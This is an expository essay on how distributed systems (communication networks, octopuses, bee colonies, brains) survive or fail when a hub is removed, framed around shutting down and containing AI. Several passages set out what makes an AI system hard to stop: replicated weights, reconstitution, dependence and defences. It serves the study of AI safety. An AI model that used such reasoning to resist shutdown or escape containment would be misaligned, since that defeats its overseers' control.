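# Disabling a distributed intelligence by attacking its hub, and what this means for shutting down and containing AI

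## What a hub does, and what it means to disable a system

Some systems have no single place where they process information or make decisions. A bee colony, a criminal network of hijacked computers and a team of AI programs sharing a job all consist of separate members that exchange signals, and it is rarely obvious which part to attack to stop the whole system. Engineers, biologists and police forces have each had to ask what happens when such a system loses its hub, a part that many other parts depend on for orders, messages, memory, power or replacements. The question also matters for AI safety because it bears on shutdown, which stops an AI system from running, and containment, which limits what the system can reach while it runs.

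Some people argue that cutting off the hub stops a system because its members depend on the hub, while others argue that the system has no hub to cut off. Each side is right about some systems. A telephone exchange that carries every call in a town is a single point of failure, a part whose loss alone stops the whole system. The English language has no such part. Most of the systems people argue about lie somewhere in between, because they depend on a single part for some functions but not for others.

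### Baran's three networks

The usual vocabulary comes from Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, a research institute then working for the US Air Force. In *On Distributed Communications* (1964), he asked how several hundred communications stations could stay in contact with one another after an enemy attack.

A centralised network has one hub, and every other station connects to it in the shape of a star. Destroying the hub ends communication among all the others. A decentralised network has several linked hubs, which join several stars into a larger star, with an additional link that closes a loop. It does not always rely on one point, but Baran warned that losing a few nodes could still destroy communications. A distributed network is a grid or mesh of many roughly equal stations with several links each. Each station connects only to those nearest to it, according to RAND's summary of Baran's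 *A Briefing on the Distributed Adaptive Message-Block Network* (1965). Everyday usage is looser. In *The meaning of decentralization* (2017), the programmer Vitalik Buterin complained that a popular answer on a question-and-answer site showed much the same diagram with the words "decentralized" and "distributed" swapped.

Baran simulated attacks on a grid of 324 nodes, 18 to a side. He gave every node the same chance of destruction and measured the share of nodes that survived and could still reach the largest surviving group. If an attack destroys half the nodes, that share can't exceed half however the nodes are linked, so he focused on the extra loss from broken communications. With about three times the minimum number of links needed to join all the nodes, the extra loss was negligible even under very heavy attack, and adding more links helped little. But the curves had sharp break-points,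 beyond which the network rapidly fell apart. Giving every node the same chance of destruction suits a grid, where no node matters much more than its neighbour. The results are of little use for predicting what happens when a few nodes hold most of the links and the attacker picks those.

A mesh of wires is not much use if a central office has to choose every route, so Baran had each node work out routes from passing traffic. Every message carries a counter that starts at zero and goes up by one at each relay. If messages from station E reach a node with a count of 7 over link 1 and a higher count over link 2, link 1 is the shorter way back to E. The node sends its own messages for E over link 1, and uses link 2 if link 1 is busy or destroyed. Each node keeps these counts in a routing table and gives recent ones more weight, so after damage the table gradually shifts to routes that still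 work. In a simulation of 49 stations that started with blank tables, the stations found efficient routes to every connected station within half a second of simulated time.

Spare links protected the network much less when messages couldn't be rerouted after damage. When Baran gave each pair of stations three separate paths chosen beforehand, communication dropped markedly even if nodes or links were only slightly unreliable.

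Baran also considered an attacker who tries to cut the grid in two. To have a better than 90 per cent chance of severing a cross-section of 32 links, the attacker would need 288 weapons, each with an even chance of destroying its target. Even then, the largest group would hold almost half of the original stations, assuming what he called "hidden alternative command". The assumption matters because a group of stations can remain fully connected but have nobody left to give orders.

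### Five things that can be central or spread out

RAND's *On a Distributed Command and Control System Configuration* treats command as a problem of its own. It discusses command systems that work after an attack only if a few central command posts survive. Command here means deciding who does what. A coordinator is a member that assigns work to the others, and it may also carry their messages.

Communication means carrying messages between members and helping them find one another. Nottingham points out in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* that two people in a chat may exchange messages directly but still need a third party to discover each other's address. Shared memory is the common record that members read and write, such as a task list or a ledger. Execution means running the system on physical hardware, which needs power. Replenishment provides the new members,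 money and repairs that the system needs to last.

For AI, execution means running a trained model to produce output, which is called inference. The model is physically a large file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run copies from it. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools that let it take actions over many steps, such as searching a database, writing a program and then running it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) observes that the same model can pose different risks when it answers single questions than when surrounding software gives it tools, memory and the chance to continue with less supervision. An agent cannot act without inference, even if its notes and tools are intact, but deleting one copy of the weights leaves every other copy usable.

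An invented example shows how the five functions can exist separately. Ten AI agents are translating an archive of 10,000 pages. Each runs on its own computer in a different city and translates 200 pages a day, so together they need five days.

| Function | How the ten agents arrange it | What happens if the central part goes |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Each agent picks its own next page | There is no central part |
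| Communication | The agents message one another directly | There is no central part |
| Shared memory | One server holds the list of pages already taken | Agents go on translating but duplicate each other's work |
| Execution | Ten computers, all of which send their text to one company for inference | All ten agents stop at once |
| Replenishment | One account, with credit for three weeks, pays the bills | Nothing changes for three weeks, then all ten agents stop |

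This system is distributed across many computers but centralised in how they are paid for. An attacker could not work out what to target from either description alone.

Buterin's essay, which the Foundation for Economic Education republished as *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*, makes a similar separation between how many machines make up a system, how many people or organisations control them, and whether the whole behaves like a single object. A blockchain has many machines and no one in control, yet the machines keep one agreed ledger. Military organisations often separate the functions on purpose. The US armed forces' doctrine publication *Cyberspace Operations* describes joint forces as relying mainly on central planning with decentralised execution.

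Spreading out one function can leave others centralised. Nottingham argues that efforts to decentralise often just move the centralisation elsewhere, such as into governance or the software that everyone runs. Large cloud and mobile operators keep plenty of spare equipment, but he notes that they generally rely on a single codebase and a unified control plane (the software that manages all the rest), and either can cause a widespread failure. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables the original and its backups together. Buterin gives the example of an aircraft whose four engines all came from one factory, where one employee built the same fault into each. The ten translating agents would have a similar weakness even if they switched to ten separate inference companies, if all ten ran the same faulty version of the model.

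### What can follow the loss of a hub

A system that loses a hub may halt, as the ten agents do without inference. It may weaken, with its members working more slowly or producing worse results, as the agents do without their page list. It may also split into fragments that each go on working, or it may recover.

Buterin's rough test for fragments is whether both halves of a system would fully operate as independent units if it were cut in half, users included. BitTorrent file-sharing and the English language do well on this test, but a blockchain does not, because its members need to agree on one record. Baran's measure was stricter, since it treated small groups cut off from the largest one as ineffective. That suits a general who needs the surviving force to act as one, but Baran's measure can understate the danger from a harmful system, because a fragment it counts as ineffective may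 still be able to do damage.

A system can recover in two ways. Failover means switching to a backup that somebody prepared before the working part was lost. Reconstitution means that the survivors build a new hub, whether or not anyone planned for it. Buterin describes an online community that meets on one central forum but has an understanding that everyone will leave for another if the owners turn malicious. Closing the forum would interrupt the community but probably not end it, because the members' will to stay together doesn't depend on the forum. The ten agents could do something similar after losing their page list. They can still contact each other directly, so they could pool their records of the pages they had taken and put a new list on another server.

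These outcomes can also follow one another. A system that halts on Monday may be running again on Wednesday, so an observer who stopped checking on Tuesday would report a successful attack.

So "disabled" means little without a task and a length of time. *Cyberspace Operations* defines its terms by amount and duration. Denying a target means reducing its accessibility, operation or availability "by a specified level for a specified time". Degrading it means taking away a stated percentage of its capacity. Disrupting it means stopping it completely but temporarily, and destroying it means stopping it completely, permanently and beyond repair.

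The effect of a loss depends as much on the task as on the percentage of capacity lost. Suppose the archive must be finished in five days. Losing one of the ten agents at the start removes only a tenth of the capacity, but the job fails because the other nine will have translated only 9,000 pages by the deadline. Losing inference for two days stops all work during that time, but does no lasting harm if the client can wait a week. Closing the account that pays for new credit doesn't affect this job, because the existing credit outlasts it. Anyone who wants to stop a dangerous system likewise has to work out how long the interruption must last and what the system could finish before it begins.

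### "Can't we just unplug it?"

The debate about AI often comes down to whether we can just unplug it. In *Can't we just unplug it?*, Oliver Sourbut recounts hearing this question from officials at the British foreign ministry. Technical writers usually answer that a system may have an incentive to prevent its operator from switching it off, because doing so can often help it do its task better. Sourbut sets motives aside and asks what makes a system mechanically hard to stop.

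He listed six properties, any one of which might be enough if it were strong enough. A system may become powerful faster than people can react. Its power or harmful aims may also go unnoticed until it is too late. Robustness, in his sense, is the lack of a single point of failure, so anyone trying to stop the system has to find and strike every point. Dependence means that other valuable things would suffer if the system stopped, so the people who rely on it have reason to resist. A system may also have defences, from cyber capabilities to legal protection. Finally, it may expand by copying itself or growing, which provides spare members and a means of repair.

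Only robustness and expansion are directly about hubs. A system with one plug in one known building could still be hard to shut down because it is fast, unnoticed, well defended or too useful to lose. Dependence also raises Sourbut's question of who "we" are, since the people who want to pull the plug are often not the people who would be harmed by it. He expected dependence to cause the earliest difficulties with AI, perhaps as much through emotional attachment as through economic need. A system can also be robust without scheming to stay on. Engineers already design ordinary software to keep running when some of its computers lose power, and Sourbut saw every reason to expect the same of AI systems. He found it unclear what could be done about that.

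Sienicki and Sienicki accept much of this, but write that distribution does not make a network "inherently uncontrollable". They argue that switching a model off is a practical and effective safeguard when people can notice the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt those components without creating a worse hazard. Stopping a component may not be enough when it is only part of a larger process. Other copies may still be running, or people and software may already have acted on the model's output, and those effects remain after the model is off. Isolation boundaries, monitoring, coordinated authority to act and rehearsed shutdown procedures can keep intervention possible, provided someone checks them against the whole process and not just a single machine.

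Both texts argue from principle and analogy, and neither tests its claims experimentally. Sienicki and Sienicki do frame the dispute so that evidence could settle it. Stopping one instance of an AI system ends the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on that instance or if someone can stop them too. The ten translating agents all depend on one inference company, so that company can halt them all with one decision. If each agent had its own copy of the weights and a computer able to run it, stopping them all would take ten separate actions in ten cities, and whoever took those actions would first have to know that there were ten agents.

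## Removing the best-connected points from a network

Baran's simulated attacks struck stations at random, but an attacker with a map would pick the best-connected ones first. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, simulated both random and targeted removal. Network scientists call a point with very many links a hub, whether or not the other points depend on it.

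Albert and two fellow physicists began with two artificial networks, each with 10,000 points and 20,000 links. In the first, every pair of points had the same chance of a link, so most points ended up with about four. The second grew one point at a time, and each new point was more likely to link to points that already had many links. This produces a scale-free network, in which most points have very few links and a handful have very many. The physicists then deleted points, either at random or in order from most links to fewest. They measured the average number of links on the shortest route between two points, and the share of points in the largest connected group.

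Deleting 5 per cent of the points at random left paths in the scale-free network as short as before, because most points have few links and hardly any routes pass through them. Deleting the best-connected 5 per cent doubled the average path length, and deleting about 18 per cent in this way broke the network apart. In the evenly wired network, random and targeted deletion had similar effects, because no point had many more links than the rest.

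They repeated the deletions on maps of two real systems. The internet map had 12,200 links between 6,209 autonomous systems, which are networks each run by a single operator such as an internet provider. Deleting 2.5 per cent of these networks at random, or about 155, had no effect on path length. Deleting the best-connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled it, and at about 3 per cent the map broke into small fragments. The web map covered 325,729 pages and roughly 1.5 million links. Random deletions again did little, but the map fell apart when they deleted the 6.7 per cent of pages with the most outgoing links, or almost 22,000 pages. According to the review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, food webs break up after losing about 95 per cent of species at random, but only about 20 per cent if the best-connected species go first.

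The web result is less certain than the others. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, cite separate work in which the web stayed well connected after all homepages with five or more links were removed. The two findings are hard to reconcile, though they may differ because the teams sampled different pages and defined "connected" differently. In any case, Albert and colleagues deleted points from a computer file, so the remaining networks and pages could not respond.

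### When a large connected group can exist

Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived a simple test for networks wired at random. Let k be the number of links a point has, and suppose a message travels along a randomly chosen link. It is 50 times as likely to arrive at a point with 100 links as at a point with 2, because the first has 50 times as many link ends. The chance of arriving at any given point is proportional to its k, so the average number of links at the point of arrival is

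K = (average of k²) ÷ (average of k)

The message came in on one of those links, which leaves K − 1 links, the branching factor, to carry it onward. Suppose every point forwards the message along all its other links. If the branching factor is above 1, each step reaches more points than the last and the message can spread through a sizeable share of the network, but if it is below 1, the message soon dies out. A large connected group therefore needs K − 1 > 1, or K > 2. Cohen and colleagues credit Molloy and Reed with finding this condition in 1995.

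Now remove a share p of the points at random. Each onward link leads to a surviving point with probability 1 − p, so the branching factor falls to (1 − p)(K − 1). The network breaks up when this drops to 1, which happens at

p = 1 − 1/(K − 1)

If every point has three links, K is 3 and the threshold is one half. A few hubs raise the threshold a lot because squaring the number of links gives them so much weight in K. Cohen and colleagues estimated that K is roughly the cube root of the number of points for a network like the internet. With a million points, K is about 100, so about 99 per cent of the points would have to fail at random to reach the threshold.

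The test can fail badly when the wiring isn't random. Gross and Barth (2022) point out in *Network Robustness Revisited* that a network can have a branching factor of 100 and no large group. An example would be a thousand separate groups of 102 points, in which each point links to every other point in its own group and to none outside it.

### Ten hubs among 1,000 points

A hypothetical network of 1,000 randomly wired points shows how much the effect of removing hubs depends on the other points. Ten points are hubs with 100 links each. The other 990 have two links each in one version of the network and three in the other.

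In the two-link version, the average of k is (10 × 100 + 990 × 2) ÷ 1,000 = 2.98. The average of k² is (10 × 10,000 + 990 × 4) ÷ 1,000 = 103.96. K is therefore 34.9, so random failures would have to remove 97 per cent of the points to break up the network.

Removing the ten hubs takes away only 1 per cent of the points. But the hubs hold 1,000 of the 2,980 link ends, so about a third of the ordinary points' links led to a hub and no longer work. A message that arrives at an ordinary point has one other link to leave by, which still works with probability 1,980 ÷ 2,980, or 0.664, so the branching factor is 0.66. If each ordinary point had three links, a larger share of links would survive and the message would have two ways onward instead of one.

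| | Two links each | Three links each |
|---|---|---|
| Link ends on the ten hubs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Link ends on the 990 ordinary points | 1,980 | 2,970 |
| K before the attack | 34.9 | 27.4 |
| Random-removal threshold | 97% | 96% |
| Share of ordinary points' links that survive the attack | 0.664 | 0.748 |
| Ways onward from an ordinary point before the attack | 1 | 2 |
| Branching factor after the attack | 0.66 | 1.50 |

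The two-link network breaks into about 330 chains averaging three points each, and even the longest will usually have fewer than twenty. In the three-link network, the largest group contains about 96 per cent of the surviving points, according to Gross and Barth's equations. The difference comes from one extra link per ordinary point. Both networks lost the same ten hubs and had looked almost equally safe against random failure.

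The method comes from *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2001), which treats the removal of hubs as a random loss of links among the remaining points. This is reasonable if the wiring is random, because every ordinary link then has the same chance of leading to a hub. *Comment on "Breakdown of the Internet under Intentional Attack"* (2001) corrects another part of the calculation. The original paper replaced whole-number link counts with a smooth curve, which made scale-free networks look much more resilient than they are.

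The example is flawed because purely random wiring would send about a third of each hub's 100 links to the nine other hubs, so many of those links would be duplicates. If two hubs can share only one link, at least 91 of each hub's links must go to ordinary points, and the attack removes more of the ordinary points' links. The branching factor then drops to at most 0.54 in the two-link network and 1.39 in the three-link network. The two-link network still falls apart, and the three-link network still holds together, with roughly 90 per cent of its surviving points joined.

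### Where the well-connected routers sit

The strongest criticism of the internet result came from engineers. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) argued in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* that the best-connected routers, the machines that forward internet traffic, are at the edge of the network rather than in the middle. A router can handle only a limited amount of traffic, so it can serve many slow links or a few fast ones. Long-distance cables are also expensive, so engineers have reason to merge the traffic of many users near the edge and send it through the core on a few fast lines. In Abilene, for example, an American academic network whose backbone joined routers in 11 cities, each core router had few links, and any router with a great many links was in a local network at the edge.

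Doyle and colleagues built several small model networks with the same list of link counts but different arrangements of links. One had its best-connected routers at the centre, as the scale-free account suggests, and another was modelled on Abilene. The hub-centred network could carry only 4.9 billion bits per second, compared with 576 billion for the Abilene-like one, because its central hubs became bottlenecks. The team then deleted the routers whose loss would do the most damage, one after another, up to about a fifth of the total, and let the traffic find new routes. The hub-centred network was fragile, while the Abilene-like one still carried more traffic after substantial damage than the hub-centred one did intact. Losing a well-connected router at the edge of the Abilene-like network cut off only its own low-bandwidth users.

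The networks have identical link counts, so they also have identical values of K. The formula would therefore give the same result for both, although one is fragile and the other robust. Because it assumes random wiring, it leaves out the differences in wiring that an attacker needs to know.

Despite this criticism, Albert and colleagues' figures may be right for the map they used. But they deleted autonomous systems, and a large operator's network may contain many routers in different cities. Their figures therefore don't show that someone could break up the physical internet by destroying a few well-connected machines. Doyle and colleagues give good reasons to think otherwise, and add that existing claims of scale-free structure among routers may rest on misread measurements.

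### Attacking from an incomplete map

Even where hubs hold a network together, the attacker has to find them, though partial knowledge can help a lot. *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies* (2005) considers an attacker who has only a 0.2 probability of recognising each of the top 1 per cent of hubs. The share of points that must be removed to break up the network still falls from practically all to about a quarter.

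But in the simulations in *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks* (2006), an attack on a model of the internet became far less effective if it missed the biggest hub, which had 1,458 links in a network of about 6,470 points. The two findings are compatible because the first compares attacking with a poor map to attacking with no map, while the second compares a poor map to a perfect one.

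In the two-link example, a complete attack leaves each chain of survivors with two loose ends where links to hubs used to be. If the attacker misses one of the ten hubs, each end has a one-in-ten chance of still being attached to it, so 19 per cent of the chains stay connected through that hub. They form a group of about 190 points, roughly ten times the size of the largest group that a complete attack would leave.

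### The smallest set of points to remove

The points with the most links aren't always the best targets, because they often link to one another, and an attacker who removes several may be damaging the same part of the network repeatedly. In *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, Morone and Makse (2015) looked for the smallest set of points whose removal breaks up the largest connected group. No known method finds the exact answer quickly for every large network, so they developed an approximation.

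To score a point, the program takes every point a set distance away, subtracts 1 from each one's number of links and adds up the results. It then multiplies this sum by the first point's number of links minus 1. At a distance of one step, a point with three links to hubs that have 50 links each scores 2 × (49 + 49 + 49) = 294, while a point with ten links to points that have two links each scores 9 × 10 = 90. The program removes the point with the highest score, recalculates the scores and repeats until no large connected group remains.

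This method completely broke up a network of 469,013 Twitter users. After the same number of removals, rival methods, including removing the users with the most links, still left 30 to 70 per cent of the network connected. The rivals needed about 50 per cent more removals to break it up completely. Morone and Makse also used the phone contacts of 14 million people in Mexico to plan a vaccination campaign, and their method needed half a million fewer vaccinations than the best rival. Some of the most valuable targets had few links but were surrounded by hubs, so an attacker who only counted links would have missed them.

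Morone and Makse also found that scale-free networks are much harder to break up when no point has only one link. If every point has at least three links, an attacker who removes the most-linked points first has to remove 40 to 50 per cent of all points to break up the network. Much of the supposed fragility of scale-free networks therefore comes from points with only one or two links, which agrees with the worked example.

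### Overload after the loss of one point

An attacker may need to remove only a single point if the others have to take over its work. Motter and Lai modelled this by sending one unit of traffic between every pair of points along the shortest route. A point's load is the number of these routes that pass through it, and its capacity is its normal load plus a fixed percentage. When a point disappears, its traffic moves to other routes. Any point whose new load exceeds its capacity also fails, and this repeats until no more points fail.

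In scale-free networks of about 5,000 points with 20 per cent spare capacity, removing the single most heavily loaded point shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even with 100 per cent spare capacity, the largest connected group shrank by more than a fifth. Evenly wired networks with three links per point had no such cascades, even with 5 per cent spare capacity. On a map of the internet's autonomous systems, losing one major network could disconnect more than 20 per cent of the rest when spare capacity was 40 per cent or less.

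In the electricity grid of the western United States, by contrast, removing the best-connected points did not set off large cascades, but removing one heavily loaded point cut the largest connected group to less than half its original size, even when every point had double the capacity it normally needed. An attacker relying only on a map of links would therefore have chosen the wrong target.

Large collapses may be harder to cause in practice than in the model, because in the model failed points never return and nobody intervenes. In *Cascade control and defense in complex networks* (2004), Motter found that defenders could drastically shrink a cascade by shutting down selected additional points and links right after the attack. Doyle and colleagues also describe the real internet as having several backbones that run well below capacity and can take over each other's traffic. Cascades matter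 most in systems where a failed member's work has to move to others with little spare capacity. If members don't take over each other's tasks, losing one adds no load to the rest.

### Survivors that make new links

Deleting points from a fixed map also doesn't show whether the remaining points would reconnect. People can exchange new phone numbers, and the hijacked computers in a peer-to-peer botnet (a criminal network without a central server) can look for new contacts.

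The survivors may not need many new links to reconnect. In the two-link example, the attack destroys about 830 links. Adding 117 between randomly chosen survivors would bring the branching factor back to 1, the point at which a large group can begin to form. Ruling out duplicate links between hubs raises the number needed to about 165. Under the original approximation, adding 495 links, or one for every two survivors, would bring about 92 per cent of them back into one group. The survivors would have to find each other without the hubs, for instance from addresses they had stored before the attack. An attacker who also removes the stored addresses might delay the repair much longer than one who removes only the hubs.

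Jang, Bianconi and Min (2026), in *Feedback percolation on complex networks*, modelled networks that react to their own condition. The standard theory gives each part of a network a fixed chance of being active. In their model, that chance depends on the current size of the largest connected group. Depending on the rule, the group can suddenly jump in size, grow and shrink in a regular cycle, or fluctuate chaotically. A rule that activates more parts when the group shrinks might help it recover, while the opposite rule might turn a small loss into a collapse. The model is only a partial answer to the objection, because it switches parts on and off but does not describe survivors searching for new partners. It suggests that a fixed map cannot predict whether a network will recover from initial damage or collapse, because the outcome can depend on how the survivors respond.

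### What the members can still do

All these methods measure which points can reach each other, or how much traffic can pass between them, but a network can stay connected and still be of little use. Cohen and colleagues found that near the breaking point, the average distance between two points grows with the square root of the size of the connected group, while in a healthy network it grows only with the logarithm. Messages may then have to pass through so many points that communication becomes very inefficient before the network splits. Connections can even help an attacker. Doyle and colleagues considered the internet well protected against parts that disappear but highly vulnerable to parts that someone hijacks and keeps running, because those parts can spread harm through the working connections.

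A network can also break into disconnected pieces while its members keep working. In the two-link example, the branching factor is 0.66 whether the 990 survivors are telephones or computers, but the damage differs. Telephones would be almost worthless in chains of three. If each survivor were a computer with its own power supply, its own copy of a program and a task it could finish alone, all 990 would keep working, and the attack would have ended only their ability to coordinate.

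## Octopuses, bee colonies and the human brain

People often describe octopuses, bee colonies and the human brain as distributed. Experiments and injuries show that losing the supposed centre affects each differently, because the centre does a different job in each. An octopus arm, for example, can keep moving after it loses contact with the brain, much as a computer with its own program and power supply can keep running after it is disconnected.

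### Octopus arms without a brain

Only about a third of an octopus's neurons are in its central nervous system (Zullo, Gutnick and colleagues, 2020, *Octopus Vulgaris Uses Proprioceptive and Tactile Information to Direct The Movement*). The rest are in the peripheral nervous system, which includes the eight arms and their many kinds of sensory receptors. This layout led early researchers to question how much of what the arms feel reaches the brain.

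An octopus reaches by sending a bend along its arm towards the tip. Sumbre, Gutfreund and colleagues (2001), in *Control of octopus arm extension by a peripheral motor program*, found that an arm disconnected from the brain, when stimulated mechanically or electrically, extended in almost the same way as an intact animal's arm. *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion* estimates that the brain has to control only three or four variables for this movement: two for the direction of the arm's base, one for the wave of stiffening that pushes the bend forward, and possibly one for how the arm lengthens. The arm's own nerves and muscles control the rest of the movement.

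Severed arms can also grip with their suckers, probe and recoil from harmful contact, according to the review *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus*. *Designing Brains for Pain* describes an experiment in which isolated arms accepted a sardine but rejected one soaked in quinine, a bitter chemical. When experimenters removed only the upper part of the brain, the animals could no longer reject objects, although a severed arm could. The lower part normally suppresses the rejection reflex, and one region of the upper part counteracts this. When experimenters spared that region, the animals could still reject objects. Partial damage to a controller can therefore stop a behavior that would survive the loss of the whole controller, because the remaining part may keep sending signals that suppress it in the members.

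In the severed-arm experiments, the arm responded to a stimulus supplied by an experimenter, but pursuing a goal takes more than responding to a stimulus. *Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm* (Gutnick et al., 2011) describes a maze in which an octopus had to guide a single arm into one of three compartments, with a visual mark on the correct one. The octopuses learned to do it. An arm has no eyes, so the animal had to combine what it saw with information about where the arm was, which requires the central brain.

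Later maze experiments tested whether the brain also uses what an arm feels. In *Use of Peripheral Sensory Information for Central Nervous Control of Arm Movement* (2020), Kuba and colleagues gave octopuses a choice of two routes that they had to tell apart by touch or by the arm's own motion. Octopuses that had learned the right choice could also make it with arms they had not used before, according to *Do octopuses' arms have a mind of their own?*, a summary by OIST, the Japanese research institute involved. If each arm had learned separately, an unused arm would have had to learn the choice from scratch. The researchers concluded that the learning happens in the brain, though they don't know where the brain stores what it learns.

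A severed arm can therefore still make its usual movements, but no longer in pursuit of the animal's goals. It can grip a sardine that touches it, but it can't head for a marked compartment or use what the animal has learned about mazes.

### How a bee swarm chooses a nest

A honeybee queen lays her colony's eggs but doesn't direct it. The workers make most collective decisions among themselves. The best-studied example is the choice of a new home. In spring the queen leaves the old nest with thousands of bees, and the swarm waits in a cluster while some bees look for a cavity. In *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and Passino recount how the zoologist Martin Lindauer noticed bees dancing on the surface of such a cluster. The dancers carried no nectar or pollen, so they were probably not advertising food, and he wondered whether they were scouts reporting nest sites.

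A returning scout performs a waggle dance to show other bees where a site is and how good it is. The better the site, the more intensely she dances and the more scouts she attracts to it. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study* notes that most of the bees never visit any site and that most scouts visit only one, so hardly any bee can compare the options directly. The colony compares them through the competition between dances. Scouts that favour different sites also give each other stop signals, and a scout that receives several becomes uncommitted again.

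*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* turns this into an equation. Let A and B be the shares of bees committed to two sites and U the uncommitted share. Then

growth of A = (d × U) − (l × A) + (r × U × A) − (s × B × A)

where d is the rate at which uncommitted bees discover site A, l the rate at which its supporters lose interest, r the strength of their recruiting, and s the effect of stop signals from supporters of site B. Suppose half the bees are uncommitted, 30 per cent support A and 20 per cent support B. If r is 1 for A and 2 for B because B is the better site, recruitment adds 0.15 to A and 0.20 to B per unit of time. The better site gains recruits faster even though it started with fewer supporters. Nothing in the equation represents the queen.

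Scouts at a site respond to the number of other scouts there. Once there are enough to form a quorum, they act without waiting for every scout to agree. *Initiation of Absconding-Swarm Emigration in the Social Wasp Polybia occidentalis* summarises the steps that follow in bees. The scouts return to the cluster and run over the other bees while making short, rising sounds called piping, which prepare the swarm for flight. Excited bees then push through the cluster in zigzags, buzzing their wings, which triggers takeoff. In the air, scouts streak through the swarm towards the new nest, and the others follow.

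The process works well, at least on a small sample. Seeley and Buhrman (2001) offered swarms five nest boxes, one of high quality and four merely acceptable. The swarms chose the best box in four of five trials. If they had chosen at random, they would have done this well or better less than 1 per cent of the time.

No single scout is essential to this process. Killing half of them at random would leave every share in the equation unchanged, though a quorum would take longer to gather. But an attacker could delay the decision without killing any scouts. To test the quorum rule, biologists offered four swarms five nest boxes close together in one trial and a single box in another. Scouts spread themselves among the five boxes, so no box quickly gathered many scouts, and the swarms took much longer to start piping and take off. In computer systems as well as in swarms, a quorum prevents a group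 from acting before enough members agree, but it also allows an attacker to delay the group by scattering its members.

### When a colony loses its queen

The colony can make decisions without direction from its queen, but it needs her eggs to survive. In *Group Decision Making in Nest-Site Selection by Honey Bees*, a student presentation of a research review, Morris and Wang call a split swarm a disaster because there is only one queen. A swarm in a temporary cluster has no eggs or larvae from which to raise another queen.

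An established colony can usually replace a queen that dies. Workers notice within hours that her scent is missing. They then enlarge the cells around several young larvae and feed them a rich diet of royal jelly. This works because a fertilised egg can develop into either a worker or a queen, depending mainly on how the workers feed the larva. The larvae must be no more than about three days old, because older ones have developed too far towards becoming workers. Eggs take three days to hatch, so the queen's last eggs provide suitable larvae for only about six days after her death.

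| Approximate days after losing the queen | What happens in the nest |
|---|---|
| 0 | Egg-laying stops |
| 1–2 | Workers start raising new queens |
| 6 | The last larvae become too old to turn into queens |
| 10–14 | The first new queen emerges |
| 20–30 | The new queen begins laying, if she has mated successfully |
| 21 | The old queen's last workers emerge |
| 41–51 | The new queen's first workers emerge |

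These are typical times, and bad weather can delay mating. Even a successful replacement leaves the colony without new workers for about three to four weeks, so the population falls before it recovers.

If the colony fails to replace its queen, it declines slowly. Some workers begin to lay eggs, but they have not mated, so in nearly all honeybees these eggs produce only males, which don't gather food or care for larvae. Summer workers live for about six weeks, or somewhat longer when they have no larvae to feed. The survivors can still forage and defend the nest, so a week after the queen's death the colony might look almost unaffected.

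Of the five functions, the colony has lost replenishment but kept command. It can restore replenishment only by raising a new queen from eggs or young larvae already in the nest. If these were all removed along with the queen, the workers would be unharmed but could not raise a replacement. A comparison between a group of AI agents and a beehive should therefore cover how the group gets new members as well as who gives the orders.

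### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one of the brain's two hemispheres to stop severe epilepsy. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere between the ages of three months and 11 years. Their verbal comprehension scores ranged from 91 to 118 and averaged about 105, where 100 is typical. Two of them had lost the left hemisphere, which usually handles most language, and scored 101 and 109. The six adults' perceptual reasoning scores were lower, from 72 to 95. The operation also commonly weakens one side of the body and eliminates half the field of vision.

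The scans measured which regions' activity rose and fell together while the patients rested. Kliemann and her team compared the surviving hemisphere with single hemispheres from six matched volunteers and from 1,482 other people. The patients had all seven networks that researchers usually find in healthy brains, and connections within each network were about as strong as normal. Connections between different networks were stronger than usual, and four of the six patients were above the 95th percentile of the large comparison group. This might be how one hemisphere compensates for the loss of the other. But six patients were too few to test that, and those with the greatest cognitive difficulties seemed to have the largest increases.

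Kliemann's team chose people who were doing well, so their scores are weak evidence of the usual outcome. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, invited everyone who had a hemisphere disconnected at one German hospital between 1992 and 2015, and analysed 26 of them. Full IQ scores were available for 22 people and ranged from 47 to 102, with a median of 77. The usual result is survival with substantial losses, though surgery doesn't account for the whole IQ shortfall, because disease had damaged these people's brains before the operation.

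### Small injuries that cause coma

A small injury to the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, can cause a coma, while losing a whole hemisphere does not. Parvizi and Damasio (2003), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, reviewed the MRI scans of 47 people who had had a brainstem stroke, nine of whom were in a coma. All nine had damage in a region called the tegmentum, usually on both sides, and in four of them the damage was confined to the pons, the middle section of the brainstem. Of the 38 patients who were not in a coma, 29 had damage outside the tegmentum, and the other nine had damage to only a very small part of one side of it.

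In *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions*, Fischer, Boes and colleagues (2016) narrowed the location further by comparing 12 brainstem injuries that had caused coma with 24 that had not. They found one small area in the upper pons where damage was significantly associated with coma. Scans of healthy people linked activity in this area to two regions of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The connection between those two regions was disrupted in patients with disorders of consciousness.

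The cortex has no equally clear weak spot. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* examined 171 people with cortical injuries, of whom 16 had lost consciousness for a prolonged period, 91 briefly and 64 not at all. No single injury site was associated with losing consciousness, but the risk was higher when the damage hit regions whose activity normally falls as activity in the brainstem's coma area rises.

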